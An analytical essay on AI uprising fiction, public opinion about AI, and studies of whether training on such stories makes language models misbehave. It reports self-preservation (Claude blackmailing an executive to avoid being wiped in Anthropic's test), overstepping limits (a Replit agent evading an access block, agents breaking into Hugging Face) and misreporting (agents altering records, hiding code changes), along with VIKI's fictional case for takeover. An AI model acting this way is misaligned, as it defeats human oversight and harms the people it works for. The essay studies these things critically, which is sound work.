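Calvin's best argument is that humanity never controlled its future, being at the mercy of the weather, economic forces and war. But people can argue about an economic policy and vote out the government that made it, which they can't do with a ruler whose decisions they don't know about. Calvin's trust in the Machines also rests on a guess. She admits that they might be steering the world towards a caste society or a farming one, if that would make people happiest, and that she can't say which.

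Jack Williamson had already imagined a cruder version of the problem in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, but they count stress, unhealthy habits and anything risky as harm, so people end up with nothing to do but sit with their hands folded.

In *Robots and Empire*, Daneel gives the extended rule a name. The Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three, forbids a robot to harm humanity or allow humanity to come to harm. The telepathic robot Giskard is the first to act on it. He tampers with the mind of a man who plans to make the Earth's crust radioactive within a few years. Then he allows another man to do it over many decades, because he thinks humanity will become more vigorous if it has to leave for other planets. He can't be sure he is right, and the strain destroys his brain. In a 1987 review of the novel, the critic David Langford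 translated the new law as roughly "the end justifies the means", and wondered why Asimov didn't seem worried.

Asimov did worry about the Zeroth Law a year earlier, in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), where Daneel admits that robots could never apply it in practice. Defining a human being had already been hard, and while robots can estimate an injury to one person, "humanity is an abstraction".

### From *Hardwired* to *I, Robot*

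Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) began as *Hardwired*, an original screenplay that Jeff Vintar wrote in 1995. It was a murder mystery set in one location, in which a detective questions a robot called Sonny and a computer called VIKI about a dead scientist. Years later, when Fox decided to use Asimov's title, Vintar added the Three Laws and renamed his heroine Susan Calvin. Akiva Goldsman then rewrote the script for Will Smith. The film is credited only as "suggested by" Asimov's book.

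In the 2004 film, set in Chicago in 2035, robots do the city's menial jobs and U.S. Robotics is about to put its new model, the NS-5, into homes across the country. Del Spooner, a police detective who distrusts robots, investigates the death of the company's founder, Alfred Lanning. He suspects Sonny, an unusual NS-5. But the company's central computer, VIKI, controls the ordinary NS-5s through a network link, and one night she sends them into the streets to impose a curfew. They attack the police and anyone else who resists.

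VIKI tells Spooner and Calvin that she is following the Laws. Set out in steps, her argument is this:

1. The First Law forbids her to harm a human being or to let one come to harm.
2. Humanity consists of human beings, so she must also keep humanity from harm.
3. People fight wars and poison their surroundings, and if nobody restrains them they will cause their own extinction.
4. Only robots in control of human society can prevent this, so leaving people free would be harm through inaction.
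5. Some people will resist, but hurting them is a smaller harm than extinction.
6. The First Law outranks the Second, so she must take control even if every human orders her to stop.

VIKI departs from the text in step 2. A rule that protects each person differs from one that protects as many people as possible. A doctor who may not harm any patient can't kill one to save five others with his organs, but a doctor told to save as many patients as possible might have to. Asimov does let his robots weigh one life against another. In "Evidence", Calvin says that a robot could kill a madman who was about to burn down a house full of people, if it had no other way to stop him, though the robot might go mad afterwards. But the madman is causing an immediate danger, whereas VIKI locks up millions of people who have done nothing.

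VIKI's third step is to forecast that humans will die out. She cites wars and pollution, which show that people do terrible damage but not that they are certain to die out, and she gives no date. She shows no doubt about her forecast, whereas Giskard's doubt about a forecast of this size destroyed him.

The fourth step leaves out every option between doing nothing and a coup. VIKI could have warned people, advised them, or interfered quietly, as Asimov's Machines did when they delayed a canal to keep the peace.

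In the fifth step, VIKI counts deaths as harm but not captivity. If losing freedom is a harm, the curfew harms almost everybody in the country, and the First Law forbids it. Asimov's Machines treat even hurt pride as a harm, so they would have had to reject her plan.

Step 6 is the most worrying because it is correct. The Second Law is designed to give way to the First so that nobody can order a robot to commit murder. But the same ranking means that no order can stop a robot that has mistakenly concluded that the First Law requires a coup. A better forecast or definition of harm would make that mistake less likely, but people would still have no way to correct the next one. VIKI can reach this point without hatred or the need to defend itself, which may be Skynet's motive.

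VIKI has to reprogram the NS-5s so that they can ignore the Laws when a person is hostile. This is evidence against her reading of the Laws, because if they really implied a coup, she would not have needed to reprogram the robots.

### A war with robots on both sides

The film presents VIKI's logic as sound and her lack of feeling as the problem. Sonny tells her that he sees the logic of her plan but finds it too heartless. But her argument fails at several steps, and the film's objection turns a dispute about control into a contrast between warm humans and cold machines.

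The story of Spooner's car crash makes the same contrast. A robot could save only one of two people trapped underwater. It calculated that Spooner had a 45% chance of survival and a twelve-year-old girl had 11%, so it saved him and she drowned. Spooner believes that a human being would have known to save the girl. The robot reasoned competently from the odds of survival alone, but many people would also have considered her age. VIKI likewise considers only whether people survive, not how they live. A programmer could make a machine consider these other things, and many human generals have ignored them.

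Asimov's plot about economic advice would have been hard to sell as a summer blockbuster, so in the film an army of robots carries out the takeover. These robots, the NS-5s, have smooth white faces that make them easy to tell from people, and they act together. But they act as one agent with thousands of bodies because VIKI controls them, and they return to their normal behaviour as soon as Spooner destroys her. Not all the machines join her. The NS-5s destroy the older robots, some of which try to protect Spooner from them, as the First Law requires.

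Spooner, who is prejudiced against robots, has an artificial left arm that Lanning built for him after the crash. Early in the film he chases a robot running with a handbag because he assumes it is a thief, but it is bringing its owner her inhaler. The plot then partly vindicates his prejudice by giving him a real robot conspiracy to uncover. His arm is useful in fights, but nobody doubts that he is human, so it blurs the line between human and robot less than Andrew Martin's organs did.

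Sonny crosses the line between human and machine more thoroughly. Lanning gave him emotions, dreams and the ability to choose whether to follow the Laws. Sonny used that freedom to kill Lanning at Lanning's request. VIKI was holding Lanning prisoner, and his death was the only message he could get to Spooner. Later Sonny helps to destroy VIKI. This reverses Asimov's original idea, because VIKI overthrows human government while bound by the Laws, and Sonny proves trustworthy although he can break them. Lanning was lucky, however, because Sonny could have chosen VIKI's rules instead.

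After the uprising, people pack the NS-5s into storage containers on the dry bed of Lake Michigan, even though VIKI, which had controlled them, has been destroyed. Sonny goes there too, and in the final shot he stands on a hill while thousands of robots turn to look at him. Sonny had dreamed of a man on that hill who would free the robots.

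## How uprising stories affect the public

In February 2016, pollsters telephoned 1,021 American adults and asked them to choose the best film about AI from a list. According to CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), 27% chose *I, Robot* and 18% *The Terminator*, while one in five had seen none of the films. Most Americans therefore know at least one film about intelligent machines, but it is harder to find out whether the films have changed what they think about real AI.

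Whether people see machines as an outgroup (psychologists' term for a group that people think of as "them" rather than "us") is a separate question. People could see machines that way without having watched a robot film, or love *The Terminator* and still thank a voice assistant.

### Knowing the stories

Films and television shows are among the main places where people hear about AI. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people online in eight countries in July 2019, and 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Only social media (45%) and television reports (42%) were more common sources. Just 13% cited experience of products that use AI, but the survey took place three years before ChatGPT.

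People also pick up the stories second-hand. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not taking science or technology courses, half of them before the release of ChatGPT and half after. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Seven of the eight students who thought science fiction had not influenced them still mentioned it.

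The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. The students imagined bad futures easily. One described "a kind of serious civil war, humans against robots", and another just said "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare or a robot to wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

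They may be right, but they didn't ask about any other subject for comparison. One of the students pointed out that disaster makes a better story than contentment. People might find it just as hard to describe a wonderful future for another subject, such as banking. Scriptwriters have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale threats, helps run a contest for television scripts in which AI is fair and useful. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes the winning entry, in which a murder takes place in a town where AI serves everyone equally.

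People can picture an uprising without expecting one. Only two of the 60 students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most said that it exaggerates problems that could be real, and they placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. Students in the later group relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs, probably because many had used ChatGPT by then.

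### What the polls asked

Polls that come close to asking about an uprising have used very different questions. The table compares the CBS poll, the British survey by Cave and colleagues, a Scott Rasmussen poll covered in KREM's *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*, and a survey covered in IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator*.

| Source | Sample | What people judged | Result |
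|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 1,021 US adults, 2016 | Whether human or artificial intelligence is the greater threat to humanity | 30% artificial, about two in three human |
| Cave and colleagues | 1,078 people in the UK, published 2019 | "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" | 45% concerned, 7% excited; 30% thought it likely |
| KREM | 1,004 US registered voters, 2019 | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 57% yes |
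| IBTimes UK | 2,000 British adults | How far away we are from film robots that "malfunction and kill humans" | 62% likely or very likely |

The 2016 CBS question made people choose between two threats, and the 2019 Rasmussen question didn't, so the difference between 30% and 57% doesn't show that American fear of AI nearly doubled. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and people are worse would count among the 57% but not the 30%.

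For the IBTimes UK article's question, people were reminded of killer robots in films and then asked how close the technology was. Someone who said it was close may have been thinking of robots in general rather than robots that kill people. A malfunction also isn't a revolt, since a faulty lift can kill people without turning against them.

Cave and colleagues label their statement "Uprising", a category from Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears, but the statement doesn't mention an uprising. A respondent could have answered it while imagining a future like the one in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", where the Machines are more powerful than people but never rebel. About 44% of respondents had heard the idea before. More (55%) had heard that AI might make us over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships, and more were concerned about that (51%) than about the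 "Uprising" statement.

In the same survey, only 14 people mentioned fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*. People often forget where they got an idea, so films may have influenced the others too. Still, the result is evidence against the view that the public gets its opinion of AI from films like *The Terminator*.

In the CBS poll, 68% of people also thought it a good idea for every device with AI to have an off switch. Another 15% thought it pointless because the devices would just turn themselves back on, which is a crude form of the argument about Skynet and the plug. The same poll asked where people would hide from the robot army (32% chose the nearest military base), so some answers may not have been entirely serious.

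Polls from 2026 still find more worry than enthusiasm about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found this among American adults, whose worries included work, politics, the military and data centres. Euronews (2026) covered a King's College London survey in which four in ten people said that AI has more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy, one of its authors, said the fear was about jobs, especially at entry level. Neither finding shows that people expect machines to turn on humanity. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many such surveys, warns that the balance between concern and optimism varies from one survey to another.

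When people explain their unease about AI, they often blame other people. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or politicians who never listen, and one thought governments were too weak to control "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". The "QuitGPT" boycott in 2026 also targeted human institutions, and it gained support after OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of War use its AI in military operations.

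### Testing whether the stories change opinions

Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, has asked whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the passage. Researchers cannot observe a world without the films, so they can only remind people of them, or compare people who have seen many with people who have seen few.

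In a 2018 study that they summarise on Good Authority, University of Massachusetts Amherst political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the respondents answered the film questions first and half answered them last. If thinking about killer robots on screen makes people more hostile to real ones, those who answered the film questions first should have been more hostile.

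Answering questions about films first did not make people more opposed to autonomous weapons overall, and calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the keenest fans were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

The order of the questions varied independently of people's tastes, so comparing the two orders can show cause and effect. But the comparison tests only the effect of a reminder, given to people who had mostly known about the Terminator for years. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so a small effect could have been missed. The link with viewing habits is better evidence about the films themselves, but it is only a correlation, and science-fiction fans may oppose such weapons for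 other reasons. The result for the keenest fans is the most interesting because it combines the reminder with long exposure, but it rests on a small part of the sample and needs repeating.

Carpenter (2013) argued in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that the films' influence may be overstated. Hollywood has many kinds of robot, including loyal ones, so the films alone don't explain why people talking about weapons pick the murderous kind. She suspects that these people were already worried about machines deciding to kill and chose films that matched that worry. In an early test, she also found that support for a ban was the same whether people read about a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons".

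openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* gives another reason to doubt that films frighten people into opposing the weapons. Opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. Soldiers have presumably seen *The Terminator* too, but they also know more than most people about how weapons go wrong.

In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, however, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) found that older people who listed more films with robots in them felt less anxious about robots. They surveyed 379 adults with an average age of 66, who could each list up to three films. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, the link held even when the robots they remembered were unfriendly.

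This was a survey, not an experiment, so it can't show that the films calmed anyone down. Sundar and colleagues used structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify which factors influence which and then check how well the answers fit. A model with the influence reversed might fit as well, since people who like machines may watch more robot films and remember them better. Everyone in the sample also named at least one film. By Penn State's count, 160 people named one, 129 named two and 90 named three, so the study compares people who remember one robot film with people who remember two or three.

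The two studies don't contradict each other, because a robot that fetches your pills is very different from one that chooses whom to shoot. Penn State's *Senior citizens may accept robot helpers, fear robot masters* describes related research in which older people were comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers, but Sundar warned that they may fear machines with almost human autonomy. People's reactions probably depend more on what a machine can decide for itself than on how many films they have seen.

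Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have since tried changing people's expectations directly. According to Scientific American, people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative got into a hostile loop with it, and the chatbot behaved as they had feared. Beliefs about AI can therefore affect a conversation with it. But the researchers supplied the expectations themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that films create them.

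### Robots as an outgroup

Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck studied the fear of autonomy in *Can We Control It?* (2017). They showed some people videos of robots that could disregard human commands, and showed others videos of robots that could not. Viewers who saw the autonomous robots rated robots as a greater threat to jobs, to safety and to human identity, meaning the sense that people are special and distinct from machines. They were also more opposed to research on robots.

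Both groups of viewers saw machines, so the difference in kind was the same, but only one group saw machines that could refuse an order. According to Dihal, this same ability makes people's hopes about AI unstable.

People can also treat a robot as one of their own, as Sarah Connor does when she accepts a Terminator's protection. In *Teammates First* (2017), Marlena Fraune and colleagues had people play a game in mixed teams of humans and robots, with blasts of unpleasant noise as the punishment. Participants treated humans better than robots on the whole, but they cared more about which team a player was on, so they favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other. A short game with mild punishments is weak evidence of what people would do in a war, but it does show that even an arbitrary team can matter more to people than whether a player is human.

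The humans-versus-AI framing might also reduce prejudice between people. In six studies with 3,312 participants in total, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray found that people who worried more about robot workers worried less about human outgroups. Reminding people of robot workers also made them more willing to accept someone of another race or religion as a leader or a relative, and led them to share wages more equally in a simulated economy. The researchers explain this by "panhumanism", a stronger sense of belonging to one human group.

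The researchers decided who received a reminder, which makes this better evidence than a survey. But reading about robot workers is much easier than losing a job to one, and people who lose their jobs often blame other people, such as immigrants or workers abroad. Čapek's workers turned on the robots, but that didn't unite humanity. The studies also don't consider what the robots would get from this arrangement. If robots ever have interests that matter, human solidarity that depends on excluding them would be harder to defend.

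### Differences between countries

Fear of AI varies by country. Kelley and colleagues asked people in eight countries what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". Between 30% and 33% gave a worried answer in Australia, Canada, the United States and France, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. The researchers caution that members of Indian survey panels are especially likely to give answers they think will be welcome, and that the online samples in the poorer countries lean towards city dwellers. They also classed "Skynet or Terminator" as a futuristic answer rather than a worried one.

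Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, cite a comparison of Chinese, German and British people in which the Chinese accepted AI most and feared it least. They attribute part of this difference to fiction. Mainland China was mostly closed to the outside world before the 1980s, so its readers missed the rise of cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction in which technology advances while society falls apart. The robots in the fiction they read were assistants and companions.

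Fung and Etienne argue for this explanation but don't test it, and they also offer several others, including trust in the government, economic growth and news media that follow a national strategy of promoting AI. Any of these could produce the same poll results even if novels had no effect. People may also choose their words carefully when a pollster asks about a technology that their government promotes. And Chinese people under forty grew up after the country opened, so if a lack of cyberpunk explained the difference in attitudes, that difference should be smaller among the young.

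They also cite Young and Carpenter's experiment as evidence that popular culture shapes opinion. They quote the link it found between watching films about armed AI and opposing autonomous weapons, but leave out the finding that reminding participants of such films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

Japan is an awkward case for them, as they acknowledge. Its Confucian and Buddhist heritage resembles China's, but its people trust their government less, and its animation has a strong cyberpunk tradition. Even so, in a 2020 Pew survey they cite, 65% of Japanese respondents thought AI had been good for society, compared with 37% in France. Japanese fiction includes both friendly robots like Doraemon and dark futures, so a commentator can use it to explain almost any poll result there. The poll results also vary. When Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in seven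 countries in 2007, the Japanese were not especially positive.

The answer options in a survey can affect the results as much as the country does. In the Pew survey, 69% of South Koreans said AI had been good for society. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 23% said it would be mostly good in the long term, because 60% chose "either good or bad", depending on what happens.

### Terminators in the news

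The Future of Life Institute has complained for years about how the press illustrates its warnings. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, told Scientific American. She thinks the picture makes people expect a machine with malicious intentions, when real systems have no malevolence, though she doesn't claim that AI is safe. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. If so, a Terminator at the top of an article could make its warning less convincing.

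British tabloids have used pictures of the T-800 to illustrate even fairly harmless stories about AI, according to Cave and colleagues. They were surprised that people of lower socioeconomic status were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39%, against 47% of better-off people). If the tabloids were the main source of the idea, people of lower socioeconomic status would probably be more likely to have heard it. However, Kelley and colleagues cite research that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over the years in the *New York Times* and related content.

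American defence officials use the films in another way. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem that machines may be able to make life-and-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, uses the films to think about competition with China and Russia. Reynolds (2023) notes that such references invite people to imagine a world in which "they" have Terminators and "we" don't. In the films Skynet treats rival countries alike, but in Work's version one side has the Terminators.

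The name "Skynet" can also make it harder to see who is responsible. An Associated Press article on WTOP (2026) quotes a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender. Lavender is an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The military says its analysts check the targets independently. Critics may doubt how careful those checks are, but the dispute is about how some people use a machine against others, whereas Skynet took no orders from anyone.

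Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, caused a scare when some of its posts attacked humanity and people shared them as signs of a revolt. People later questioned how many of these posts humans had written or requested. An agent's owner can tell it what to post, so a call to overthrow humanity may come from a person who wants attention. Readers can't tell from the text alone who wrote a post, and even if an agent wrote one without instructions, that would not show that the agent planned to act on it.

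In a real incident a few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to WTOP, "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July 2026, though the attack had taken place more than a week earlier, so the date marks the public alarm. Until then the name had referred to 29 August, the date in *Terminator 2*. The article says that Skynet is not at hand, and it also compares the break-in to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors work out how to open a door. That comparison is less famous but arguably better, since the velociraptors have no quarrel with humanity as a whole and get out because a company trusted its fences too much.

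## Language models trained on uprising stories

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which includes articles illustrated with a Terminator, film scripts, fan wikis, plot summaries and long arguments about Skynet's motives. Models retain some of this material; the one that Sermanet and colleagues used got Skynet's motive wrong but could recount the plot.

Knowing the plot of an uprising story does not by itself make a language model dangerous, just as a historian can know how coups work without staging one. The worry is that a model might treat the stories as information about itself.

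### How a model could learn the part

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, some of which is about AIs. If a passage begins with engineers trying to switch off a computer, a model trained on many thrillers will give a high probability to continuations in which the computer fights back. At this stage, the model is only predicting how such stories go.

Developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant, both in its written instructions and through post-training. When the model reads that someone wants to switch it off, it has to produce what an AI would do next, and part of what it has learned about AIs comes from the stories. If the model has access to email or a command line, the software carries out the actions it writes.

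In a March 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner set out the hypothesis that AIs behave worse when developers train them on writing that predicts AIs will turn against people. He called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Science fiction is only one possible source. Safety researchers have described AIs that lie to their makers in far more practical detail than films have, so the people most worried about the problem may have added to it. Turner doesn't ask these researchers to stop writing, but he wants developers to change how they train AIs.

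The hypothesis assumes that a model can learn a behaviour from a description of it, without seeing examples. Researchers have observed this and call it out-of-context learning. For example, a model trained on articles about a chatbot that always answers in German may start answering in German when a user addresses it by that chatbot's name.

### Models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch and varying what the training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The four main ones differed as follows:

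- The unfiltered model got ordinary web text.
- The filtered model got the same text without most of the documents about AI, and with more of the remaining text to make up the length.
- The third model got ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that misbehave, amounting to about 1% of the total.
- The fourth got ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that face similar temptations and behave well.

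The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from material on AI safety. One question comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. The model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while deceiving the people who check it.

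For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and other such sources, Tice and colleagues had other language models write thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. Some were written as research papers or news reports, others as science-fiction passages or film plots. They had none written for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. These held-out questions help show whether a model has learned something general about how AIs behave or only the answers to particular questions.

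The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last row is for an additional model that was trained on the documents about misbehaving AIs only at the end of pretraining.

| Training text about AI | Before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
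| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misaligned examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

The first two columns mostly support Turner. Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the misaligned share from 45% to 31%, and the drop was larger on the held-out questions. Adding misaligned examples throughout pretraining raised the share to 51% but made no difference on the held-out questions.

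However, a model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is not much evidence that it expects AIs to behave badly. The score may partly reflect confusion, because this model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, regardless of content. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so this tendency pulls a score towards 50%. Some of the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models could therefore have come from this tendency rather than from stories about bad AIs.

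The model in the last row chose the misaligned answer about three times out of four, too often to be guessing, and it did almost as badly on questions for which nobody had written documents. This is the study's best evidence that descriptions of bad AIs can make a model worse. It is also the least realistic case, because half the text in that final stage described misbehaving AIs, far more than in any ordinary collection of web pages.

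The good examples had the largest effect, reducing the misaligned share to 9%, and to 6% on the held-out questions. Filtering reduced it much less. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often describe an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any such choices. On a separate personality test, the filtered model even scored higher than the unfiltered one for traits such as narcissism. The researchers suspect that it had learned so little about how an AI should behave that its answers drifted towards chance.

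### What the filter removed

Science fiction may not account for the 14 points, because the filter also removed other kinds of text. It removed every document that named HAL 9000, Skynet or GLaDOS (the murderous computer in the *Portal* video games), but also documents that named OpenAI or a safety organisation, used technical terms such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". In total it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text.

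The published examples of flagged documents include a news report about a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript in which a speaker claims that humans and an equally intelligent humanlike species would be in "genocidal conflict with one another forever until one side lost". The speaker's claim is a clear example of the humans-versus-AI framing, and it comes from a talk show rather than fiction. The experiment can't separate the influence of fiction by Čapek and Cameron from that of podcasts, journalism and safety research.

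Tice and colleagues tested fiction more directly, but only with friendly AI characters. They added 5,219 public-domain stories to a filtered model's training data, rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The stories helped much less than the targeted documents. Most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and a story like Huck's rarely has the AI face a choice such as whether to sabotage its successor. The targeted documents also closely resembled the test, which may be the main reason they worked so well. If the friendly stories taught these models little, stories about hostile AI may have taught them little too, but the study didn't test this.

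### What post-training changed

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so the last column of the table is more relevant to real products. Tice and colleagues post-trained all the models the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on several hundred thousand comparisons between better and worse answers. The figures come from a test in which the model was also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

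The model trained with aligned examples still did best, at 9% compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained with misaligned examples throughout pretraining dropped to 21%, below both the unfiltered and filtered models, which is the opposite of what Turner's hypothesis predicts. The same pattern appeared on the held-out questions and with every version of the instructions, so it doesn't depend on one wording.

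Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. This is plausible, since a parent can more easily forbid something that a child has a word for. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and it doesn't account for the model in the last row, which was also trained on plenty of bad examples and stayed at 43% after the same post-training. The point in training at which the examples appear seems to matter as much as what they contain, and the researchers say they don't know why.

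Good examples in pretraining also failed to protect models from the effects of later training on harmful advice. After further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four main models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the one with the best record did no better than the others.

These results come from one training run per model, at about $35,000 each, so nobody knows how much they would vary between runs of the same model. The models were also too weak to work as agents. Choosing "deceive the evaluators" on a multiple-choice test is very different from actually deceiving someone, and a large model that could do so would have had far more post-training than these did.

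### The blackmail test

Anthropic's models are much larger, and the company has traced their use of blackmail in a test to this kind of text. In 2025 it put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of Anthropic's May 2026 account, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

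In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the original source of the threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who did the research, were more careful, writing in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They inferred this and did not trace the expectations to particular books or films.

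Kutasov and colleagues first considered whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but found that it had mostly failed to address it. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools on its own, so it had not taught the model how to act when working alone with access to someone's email. They think the model therefore took the test for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as such stories usually continue.

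One experiment supports them by changing the AI's name in a version of a related test, about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, but considerably more often when it had some other name. Post-training had linked good behaviour to a character called Claude, so under another name the model's behaviour depended more on its predictions about AIs in general.

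The remedies are better documented than the cause:

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations barely helped. It reduced misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, from 22% to 15%.
- When the examples also contained reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user has the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, brought it close to zero.
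- Documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. This differs from the poor results with *Huckleberry Finn*, perhaps because Anthropic's models are more capable, or because its stories include the AI's reasons for acting as it does. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

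A successful remedy doesn't prove that evil AIs in fiction caused the blackmail, though. To show that, Anthropic would have had to remove those characters from the pretraining text and train Claude again, and it has not reported doing so. Human characters in thrillers also blackmail people to save their jobs, and a model could have learned blackmail from them. The advice conversations are another reason for doubt, because they worked at least as well as the stories without featuring any AI in danger.

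The test also resembled a thriller. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark quoted by Willison (2026), that its purpose was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The affair, deadline and compromising email strongly suggested blackmail, so the 96% is a poor guide to how often an AI would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. But the result fits the explanation that models play along with stories, since a model that does this is most likely to do it when its prompt reads like a story.

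Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because the company had trained it on scenarios much like the test, a practice it dropped for later models. In a July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change, which resemble employee misconduct more than a fictional machine uprising.

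### Does later training matter more?

Readers had told the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, that publishing a story about AIs taking over might help to bring it about. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written while Claude 4 was current and before either set of results came out, the group answers that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on how a model behaves.

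Their main evidence is Claude. It mostly acts like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, and it seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, a concern found on few websites and in hardly any fictional robots. They also mention an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks. The model cheated more, but almost any later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

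They expect the balance to shift further towards later training, as companies spend more of their computing power on having models practise difficult tasks. This practice could produce dangerous habits, such as putting too much weight on finishing a job, without any influence from fiction. Their example is an AI agent from the software company Replit, which edited a critical file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a program to get around the block and then tried to talk users into making the change.

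The results since then partly support them. The gap that Tice and colleagues found between models trained on ordinary web text and on filtered text shrank from 14 points to six after post-training, and their post-training was simpler than what large companies use. Two other small models they tested, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, scored 8% and 13% without any special documents about well-behaved AIs. These models differ from the others in too many ways for a fair comparison, but they show that a low score is possible without rewriting what a model learns about AI. The AI Futures Project is probably right to call the harm from one more story about killer robots a drop in the ocean.

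The broader claim that pretraining hardly matters by the end has held up less well. The advantage from aligned examples shrank from 36 points to 25 after post-training, but that is still large. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models with a better start stayed ahead through reinforcement learning. And the blackmail test involved a kind of case that the reply doesn't cover. Later training can dominate where it supplies examples, but Anthropic had supplied none of an agent working alone, and what the model had learned earlier showed in its behavior.

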